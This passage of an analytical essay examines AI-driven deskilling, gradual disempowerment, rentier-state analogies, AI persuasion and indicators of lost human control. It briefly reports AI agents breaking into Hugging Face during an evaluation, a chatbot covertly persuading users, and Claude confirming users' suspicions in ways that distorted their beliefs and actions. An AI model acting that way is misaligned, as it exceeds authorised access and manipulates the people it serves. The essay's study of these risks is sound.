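The best-known study of AI and deskilling (Budzyń et al., 2025) concerns colonoscopy. Doctors pass a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality. Zhou (2025) reviews the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that detects suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. A study compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so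 they had already learned to work without AI.

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told *Fortune* that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI (Rogelberg, 2025). Zhou cites another study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used this kind of AI system. A habit of looking less carefully might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but three months of data are not enough to tell the two apart.

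The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The higher share of men in the later group should have raised the detection rate, because men are more likely to have adenomas. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which is a more serious gap. It is also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI. Doctors found advanced adenomas about as often as before, so they may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

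Doctors often find more adenomas while the AI is running. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, although a trial at Zhou's own clinic showed no benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may exaggerate the advantage, because working with AI could have made doctors worse at the examinations without it. Zhou thinks this claim is hard to support without studying how each trial was run.

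If it happened, it would affect how people judge the AI. Suppose doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. That is 1.6 percentage points above the Polish doctors' earlier rate but 7.6 above their later one, so the AI would seem to help more even though it had not improved. People who judge a system against unaided human work can therefore overrate it because that work has got worse.

### Learning to program with AI

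Shen and Tamkin studied people acquiring a skill rather than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz about the library, without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, or about 15 percentage points, and did not finish significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. People would need the same skills to check an AI's code. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the finding, because Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and published its own summary of the result.

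How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal:

| What participants did with the AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
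| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% |

These groups are very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers already. The quiz also came right after about half an hour's work, so it is weak evidence of what people would know after a year on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents that work more independently to reduce learning further, because the user has even less reason to think about the code.

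In the first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to preserve unaided skill.

Ordinary grades might not reveal a loss of learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. AI may not explain the gap, since exams differ from assignments in other ways, but a school that looked only at assignments would not know about it.

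### Where the next experts would come from

Most experts start in junior jobs, where an employer pays them while they learn. If AI does junior work more cheaply, each employer can save money by hiring fewer juniors and hope that rivals will train the experts it needs later.

There is some evidence that this has begun. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. Also in 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that American firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment relative to other firms, mostly by hiring less.

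But interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had barely affected earnings or hours by 2024. None of these studies covers the much more capable agents of 2026.

A profession could run short of experts many years after employers cut hiring. Suppose 1,000 people enter a profession each year, work for 40 years and count as experts after ten, so that there are 30,000 experts at any time. If employers halve their hiring, the number of experts stays the same for ten years, because people hired earlier are still gaining experience. It then falls by 500 a year. If employers notice the fall in year 15 and fully restore hiring, the number keeps falling until year 25, when it reaches 22,500. A profession that relied on AI might manage with fewer experts, but it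 would have to decide how many it needed well before a shortage appeared.

### Proofs that people do not yet understand

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted on his blog. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem almost always brought new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified until students could learn them. AI companies that treat problems as benchmarks can produce solutions without developing new ideas or making them easier to learn.

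Two months later, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, provided an extreme example. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved it in about six weeks. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It passed the check before people understood the argument, and mathematicians at Waterloo and elsewhere began writing a human-readable version.

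People no longer need to be able to produce a proof to trust that it is correct. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement it was given. Someone who knows the subject has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended, and judging whether the proof contains a useful new idea takes even more knowledge.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, answered the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, no individual can fully absorb the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, because it is spread over thousands of pages. He expects mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs collectively, as they did with this one. But the few specialists who knew the classification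 proof well grew old, and some spent decades writing a shorter one for fear that the knowledge would die with them.

Nguyen's answer requires people who want to do this work. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months. Only 9% had become more likely to stay, according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). DeepTech reports that more than half would leave if the job came down to digesting and explaining AI's proofs. Some students also said their supervisors responded to questions by telling them to ask AI, which cuts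 out the conversations through which tacit knowledge usually passes.

The survey probably overstates the danger. It began as a questionnaire about the problems AI was causing in one department, and answering was voluntary, so worried mathematicians were more likely to take part. Only 8% had decided to change their plans. *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (Powell, 2026) describes wider doubts about academic careers amid changes in American policy on research funding and foreign students, and those doubts may also have influenced the mathematicians.

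### How people could keep or regain the ability to judge

People have given up many skills without regret. Hardly anyone misses calculating square roots by hand, and a second calculator or a rough estimate will expose a bad answer. A skill is safe to lose if people can still notice failures without it, or if enough people elsewhere keep practising it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites had made it seem unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015, after the Navy became worried about attacks on satellite navigation. It could turn to the US Merchant Marine Academy for help, which had never stopped teaching it.

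AI could also train more experts than human teachers can. In a physics course at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a well-taught class. In an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school pupils, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than those who had never had AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. *AI Cosmos* (2026) also found that people learned more from a purpose-built tutor than from a plain assistant, though it compared AI systems only with one another. So AI can teach people to judge its work if it makes them do the thinking and someone tests them without it, though none of these experiments lasted long enough to produce an expert.

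Records can help people relearn a lost skill, but Fogbank and the Soviet bomb suggest that records are seldom enough. People also need a way to tell when they have succeeded, and enough time for failed attempts. People who keep records should preserve samples of good work as well as instructions, because a sample can contain a detail whose importance nobody recognised.

The most ambitious reply is that a second AI could judge the work instead of people. That works only if the judge makes different mistakes from the system it judges, and Bowkis doubted that it would. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors and each AI judge misses 10% of the ordinary ones. The table compares judges whose mistakes are unrelated with judges that all share the system's blind spot for 600 of the errors, a number chosen only for illustration.

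| Number of AI judges | Errors all of them miss if their mistakes are unrelated | Errors all of them miss if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 640 |
| 2 | 10 | 604 |
| 3 | 1 | 600 |

Adding judges helps a lot when their errors are independent, but hardly at all when they share the same errors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that real models often share errors. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

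A fairly small panel of experts could detect a shared blind spot. If the panel found 50 of the system's errors, a judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the system's would have missed about five of them, and a judge that shared its blind spot would have missed about 32. But the experts would have to find those errors without asking a similar AI where to look, so some people would need to keep doing the work unaided.

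In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that mathematics students learn both with and without AI, and that departments rely more on oral exams, mentoring and long mathematical conversations when they train and hire people. Papers alone have become poor evidence of ability now that AI can write them. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026), a mathematician who uses AI to prove theorems, calls it a fantastic tool but also wants his colleagues to decide what they need to protect "before it gets irreversibly destroyed".

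## Whether people keep the power to force a correction

Soviet customers could see that their steel was too heavy, but they could not make anyone send lighter sheets. The New York families who refused the state's tests in 2015 had more leverage, because the state needed their children's scores. Ordinary people get much of their leverage this way, because employers need their work, governments need their taxes, and armies need them as soldiers.

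Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could end this dependence, and most people's influence along with it. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of them can run without human work and thought.
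3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Societies already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area leads to losses in others. For example, a company that no longer needs many workers can spend its profits on lobbying against rules that protect them.
6. If people lose influence in every area at once, they end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and may never recover.

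The claim about rewards is close to Christiano's worry about proxies. Kulveit and colleagues add the claim about dependence. They think people underrate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

| | Why it has needed people | How AI could remove the need |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | In the United States, pay for work is about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% | AI does the work, so people earn less and have less to spend |
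| Culture | Ideas spread through people, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them | AI can produce and spread ideas whether or not people are thriving |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | AI produces the taxable income and does the work of officials, police and soldiers |

Companies would adopt AI because it was cheaper, and governments would adopt it because their rivals had. In the milder outcome, people grow richer while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, so the change could look like prosperity. In the worse outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

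Using one part of society to fix problems in another can also backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to pay every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government for their living, and it no longer relies on their taxes.

Retired people are a partial counterexample to this argument. They do little paid work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians try hard not to offend them because so many of them vote. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and no country has tried democracy with an electorate made up almost entirely of dependants.

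### Evidence from oil states

The closest historical test comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and have little need to tax their citizens' work. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) describes two ways such income could hold back democracy. Rulers who don't need taxes have no reason to offer people a say in return for them, and rulers with plenty of money can buy supporters and pay for repression. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains.

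*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, also makes the comparison, but it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and have generous public services. They better illustrate the milder outcome, since many of their citizens live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed.

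Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over long periods and found no link between greater reliance on natural resources and authoritarian rule. Many of their results suggested that resources helped democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data, which go back to 1800, and agreed that oil had no strong effect before the 1970s. But they found that after 1980, countries with little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

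Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money from oil. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over the industry. If they are right, oil began to matter politically when it began to pay for the state, as we would expect from Kulveit's argument.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, doubt that oil generally undermines democracy. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies while producing a lot of oil. Smith and Waldner think any curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and they find no evidence even for that once they correct for survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. Most of the research suggests otherwise. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) pooled earlier studies and found that oil was associated with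 less democracy overall, though the link varied between regions and kinds of institution.

The findings are more reassuring about countries that were democracies before they had oil. Wiens and colleagues used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, for example, already had strong democratic institutions when it discovered oil. Ross (2015) reports in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that other studies of democracies have reached mixed results.

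Today's democracies might keep their elections if they came to live on AI revenue, as Norway did after it found oil. But Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their government still needed them. Oil-rich democracies therefore don't show what would happen if a state hardly needed its citizens.

Some evidence on reversal comes from *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), which studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years, their scores on a democracy index had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive.

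People in these countries apparently regained some leverage when their governments ran short of money, although the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil. But the recovery began because the oil was running out, and there is no obvious reason to expect income from AI to run out.

### Whether owning capital would be enough

Tom Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he argues that humanity would keep its economic power:

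- If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, and the owners are human.
- If AI systems do earn wages, competition pushes those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more copies. The systems would have nothing left to save.
- If they somehow earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

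People would then still do most of the buying. AI might produce nearly all the news and entertainment, but people would choose what to read and watch. Davidson expects that those who chose badly would do visibly worse in life, and that others would copy people who were flourishing.

He agrees that states would have less reason to look after citizens whose work they did not need. But he doubts that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power too. If their AI were aligned, it would warn them of the danger, and they would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as one in which a small group holds extreme power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

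For most people the difference might not matter much. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, that half would receive about 2.5% of income before taxes and benefits. Davidson's argument is a good reply to the claim that humanity would lose its power, but most people would still have little power to make the owners of capital drop a bad proxy that made those owners rich.

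As a remedy, Davidson suggests that a government could use taxes on AI to give everyone some capital, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year.

Raising the money may be harder than Davidson implies. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the public finances of the European Union and finds that a fall in labour's share of income worsens deficits, because governments tax work more heavily than capital. In Wossnig's model, from *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), countries that import their AI lose much of the lasting profit to foreign owners as licence fees. Taxes on companies, robots and computing largely fail to capture this profit, and only a tax charged where the money is earned, such as a tax on digital services, captures it. These are models rather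 than observations, but they suggest that Davidson's tax would be easiest to collect in the few countries where the AI companies are based.

Jan Kulveit replied in the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that both property and taxes depend on a state willing to enforce them, so people would rely on the state even more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. Another defender of the paper answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, and it also applies to Davidson's compulsory investments, because a later government could confiscate them.

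Kulveit also doubts that people with formal authority would keep power in practice. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the name of a king who has no real say in how the government spends it. Politicians could end up in the same position if a government's AI served the institution rather than any person in it. If the AI instead obeyed the president personally, the president could become a dictator.

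A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and James II was overthrown. This makes the monarchy a poor example of a drift that nobody notices. But Parliament could resist the kings partly because they needed taxes that it controlled, so the history also supports the idea that rulers listen to those they need.

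Kulveit answered that buyers' choices offer limited protection because culture shapes what people want to buy. People with almost no money can already influence very rich people through social media. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. Another commenter pointed out that this would not be very reassuring if the owners were companies competing for attention.

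### A personal AI representative for everyone

People might keep more influence if each had an AI that understood their interests and argued for them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such systems, but Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that they would not be enough.

Companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones. A large company can already hire better lawyers than most of its customers can, but those lawyers are human, so a clever opponent sometimes outwits them. If both sides relied on AI that reasoned better the more computing power they bought, Kulveit would expect the customer to lose.

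The company's AI systems could also share information and follow one plan. The representatives of a million customers would have different instructions and would first have to agree on what they wanted, so they might find it harder to act together, even if each were as capable as any one of the company's systems.

Kulveit admits that nobody knows how differences in AI ability would affect bargaining. His research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate, but had to cut the work almost to nothing for lack of money. One commenter thought that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than people do now. Another proposed a government-run parliament in which every citizen has an equally powerful AI and rules control the debate. This would deal with the difference in computing power, provided the government also stopped rich people and companies from using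 stronger systems elsewhere.

Kulveit likewise concludes that people need something like a state that is committed to keeping its citizens powerful. But his argument also implies that states will lose their reason to keep that commitment as they stop needing their citizens. People would therefore have to secure such protections while governments still needed their citizens. *Position* makes the same point about taxes on AI. Countries that were democratic before they found oil have fared better than those that were not, which gives the point some support.

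### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios leave out most of what people do when a new technology threatens them. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and treat society as passive. He expects that people who lost their jobs or independence would organise against AI, while those who depended on the industry would organise to defend it.

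Jedlička's historical examples of such resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–12, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on strike and on hunger strike, and some have tried to spoil companies' training data. He adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

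People may also act before AI is powerful enough to replace them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a breakthrough in AI. Such a reaction could slow or stop the breakthrough. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. If he is right, people are less likely to lose their influence both worldwide and permanently.

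Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest and checks and balances. They argue that a state with powerful AI could predict unrest and stop it early, and that using one institution to restrain another can backfire. But he is right that they say little about how a struggle over AI would unfold.

However, people can resist and still lose. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, that current protests are too small to halt AI, and that a government that suppressed a revolt could end up stronger.

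AI could weaken resistance without any repression by making strikes less costly to employers. Suppose a strike stops all of a company's work and costs it £10 million a week, while meeting the strikers' demands would cost £40 million. After four weeks, the company has lost as much as it would have paid to meet the demands. If AI keeps 90% of the work going, the strike costs £1 million a week and must last forty weeks to do the same damage, which few strikers could afford.

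People who do the remaining 10% could have more leverage than before if everything else depends on it, for as long as AI can't do it. In software, Demirer and colleagues found that scarce human effort still limited what programmers released, even after AI had multiplied the amount of code. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Workers might therefore feel most secure just before they lose their bargaining power.

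### Attempts to constrain AI companies

In late 2026, American politicians still had the legal power to restrain AI companies but had not agreed on how to use it. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three major proposals from members of Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much else they would require:

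- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. It was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

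None of the three was law by 4 December, and they would not address much of the problem. A regulator could block a dangerous model and still have no power over a company that used a safe one to replace its staff or pursue a bad target.

States can act without Congress. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over an attack in July, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California collects a great deal of tax from people who work for AI companies or invest in them, so the lawsuit is modest evidence against the idea that governments will not confront an industry that funds them, though the state still depends on taxes from millions of people in other jobs.

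Workers have also had some success. American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, and their new contract barred studios from requiring them to use AI. The studios still needed them to write scripts, so the strike does not show what writers could win from a studio that could manage without them.

Local residents have some leverage that doesn't depend on anyone needing their work, because AI companies need land, electricity and often water for their data centres. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre into the city. That November, voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were an issue.

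But developers can often build elsewhere. After Tucson's vote, the developer redesigned its project to need no city water and pursued it outside the city. A town that keeps a data centre away does little to change how companies use AI unless many other places refuse too.

### Whether AI could weaken the wish to resist

People will use their power to force a correction only if they want one, and AI could persuade them that none is needed. AI is already very persuasive when it argues openly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, so it influenced people's actions as well as their stated views.

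Hidden persuasion by a chatbot looks much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

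The public has some protection against companies that might use AI to quietly talk people out of opposing them. People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can look for opposing arguments, and campaigners against AI companies can use persuasive AI too. A company that argued openly for its own interests would also risk a backlash.

However, the experiment does not rule out a slower effect. A shift of one point every eight weeks would come to about 6.5 points in a year if it kept adding up, but nobody knows whether it would do so or fade. The chatbot also argued only when the policy came up, so some users may have heard few of its arguments. Finally, the experiment concerned an economic policy, while people's views on how much power to give AI may be swayed by their own experience of using it.

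Jedlička thinks such experience could lead some people to grow attached to AI companions and defend the companies that provide them, and others to resent systems that seemed to watch or direct them. Attachment could weaken resistance even if no AI argued for its own side, and an experiment on persuasion would not detect this effect.

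## Signs that the ability to correct is failing

People who grow attached to an AI system might stop wanting to correct it and never notice the change. Clarke recommended describing the warning signs in advance so that people would recognise them, but little of that work has been done yet. In the RAND study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making.

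### One indicator for each condition

Outsiders could track something for each of the four things that correction needs: recognition of the failure, an independent measure, leverage and an alternative.

Recognition is the easiest to test. Reviewers can look for failures themselves and then check how many the institution had already recorded. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report by the inspector general of the US health department, did this for harm to hospital patients. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of the cases the reviewers found.

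To check whether measures are independent, an audit office could list the most important figures about an institution and count how many come from outside it. In a similar count for AI, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) examined 248 sources that evaluated AI models after their release and found that 211 (85%) came entirely from third parties. Even a high share does not show whether outsiders could get the data they needed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the data about it.

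| Condition | Indicator | Who could collect it | Latest reading | What would count as failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise the failure | Share of failures found by outside reviewers that the institution had already recorded | Inspectors who check a random sample of cases | At most 51%, for harm to American hospital patients in 2018 | The share falls from one review to the next |
| An independent measure exists | Share of key figures that the institution does not produce itself | A national audit office | None for institutions in general; 85% of sources in the count for AI | An important goal has no outside figure at all |
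| Someone can force a change | Years from the first credible warning to the repair | Historians or a legislature's researchers | 7 to 29 years in seven well-known cases | Few people who know the alternative are left by the time of the repair |
| People can restore an alternative | Results when a service runs without its AI system | A regulator, with observers on site | No regular series; a drop of six percentage points in the Polish colonoscopy study | The service misses a minimum safe standard, or does worse in each trial |

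Somebody should set the thresholds in the last column before the results come in, because an institution that sets its own threshold afterwards can choose one it has already met.

### How long repairs have taken

Seven cases allow a rough comparison of repair times.

| Measure | First credible warning | Repair | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets at Mid Staffordshire | Mortality ratio, 2007 | Government dissolves the trust, 2014 | 7 |
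| Wells Fargo sales goals | Internal investigator's report, 2004 | Bank drops the goals, 2016 | 12 |
| LIBOR | First large fine, 2012 | Last rates end, 2024 | 12 |
| American school-test penalties | Kentucky study, 1998 | New federal law, 2015 | 17 |
| Britain's Retail Prices Index | Statisticians' finding, 2013 | New methods, due in 2030 | 17 |
| US News law school formula | Deans' letter, late 1990s | New formula, 2023 | About 25 |
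| Soviet output targets | Liberman's article, 1962 | End of the Soviet Union, 1991 | 29 |

The median is 17 years, but some of the dates are debatable. For example, Khrushchev complained about heavy chandeliers three years before Liberman's article, and care at Stafford improved before the trust was dissolved.

The total also combines the time it takes to expose a problem with the time it takes to fix it. At Wells Fargo, more than nine of the twelve years passed before a newspaper made the problem public, and the bank dropped its goals less than three years later. With LIBOR, replacing the rates took most of the twelve years. Slow exposure suggests that warnings are not reaching anyone who can act on them, while a slow fix suggests that the measure has become hard to replace.

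Like a list of famous scandals, the list is also biased, because it leaves out measures that nobody has repaired and that therefore have no repair time. A better method would be for auditors to collect a hundred credible warnings from 2010 and count how many had led to a repair by 2020, so that unrepaired cases would lower the score.

Whether 17 years is too long depends on how quickly the alternative disappears. In the earlier example of a profession with 30,000 experts, 23,000 would remain after 17 years if employers stopped hiring altogether, but only 11,000 would remain after 29.

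### Anthropic's study of its own users

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, is the largest attempt so far to measure a loss of human control from real AI use. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions go against their values. A person who asks an AI to write a public comment on a planned development, and submits it although it misstates their view, is disempowered in the third way. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, does not count by itself.

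Researchers can't see a user's real values in a chat, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, reports severe disempowerment potential in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Typically, users asked the AI to confirm a suspicion or tell them what to do, and it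 did.

Sharma and colleagues also found signs of actual harm. In about 0.05% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in about 0.02% they had acted against their values, such as by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret something may not return to tell the chatbot.

The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase. But the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to discuss personal troubles, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

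The severe rates are also uncertain because the AI rater may have marked harmless conversations as severe. A commenter under *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, who had read only the abstract, suspected that false positives alone could exceed so low a rate. If the rater wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting beliefs, it would make about 500 such mistakes in a million conversations, and the study's rate implies only about 760 severe cases in that million. When the researchers compared the rater with people, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. That is reassuring about the broad pattern but doesn't show how many of the rare severe cases are real.

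Users' ratings are more worrying than the rates. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Their approval fell below average when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it, but users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved. A company that used satisfaction as its proxy would get no warning from those users and might train its AI to produce more conversations like theirs.

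The study is a limited indicator for whole societies because it covers one company's product, analyzes each conversation in isolation, and does not test whether voters or regulators could change an institution. Anthropic also controls the data, so the measure is not independent. But the researchers published their rating instructions, which other companies could use on their own chatbots.

### Measures of who decides

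Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for society as a whole, including AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it. A website called *Tracking AI Influence* has begun to gather such figures.

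Most of these figures would measure how much people have delegated to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this delegation from losing the ability to reverse it. A country where AI earned half of national income might still be able to change course, while one where it earned a tenth might not.

Moon and Boudreaux's metrics come closer to measuring control. They are based on decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a question if their members agree. In a five-member committee that votes by majority, any three members form a smallest decisive coalition. If AI systems held two of the five seats, every decision would still need at least one human vote, but with three seats they could settle everything without one. Moon and Boudreaux would track how many such coalitions exist, how small they are and how many humans they contain. In the extreme case, a single smallest coalition decides every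 question.

Counting votes can miss a loss of control. Moon and Boudreaux point out that AI can also gain influence by choosing which options reach the people who vote. If a human member approves whatever the AI recommends, the tally would still record a human vote. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations directly test whether they could restore human decision-making.

### Critical slowing down

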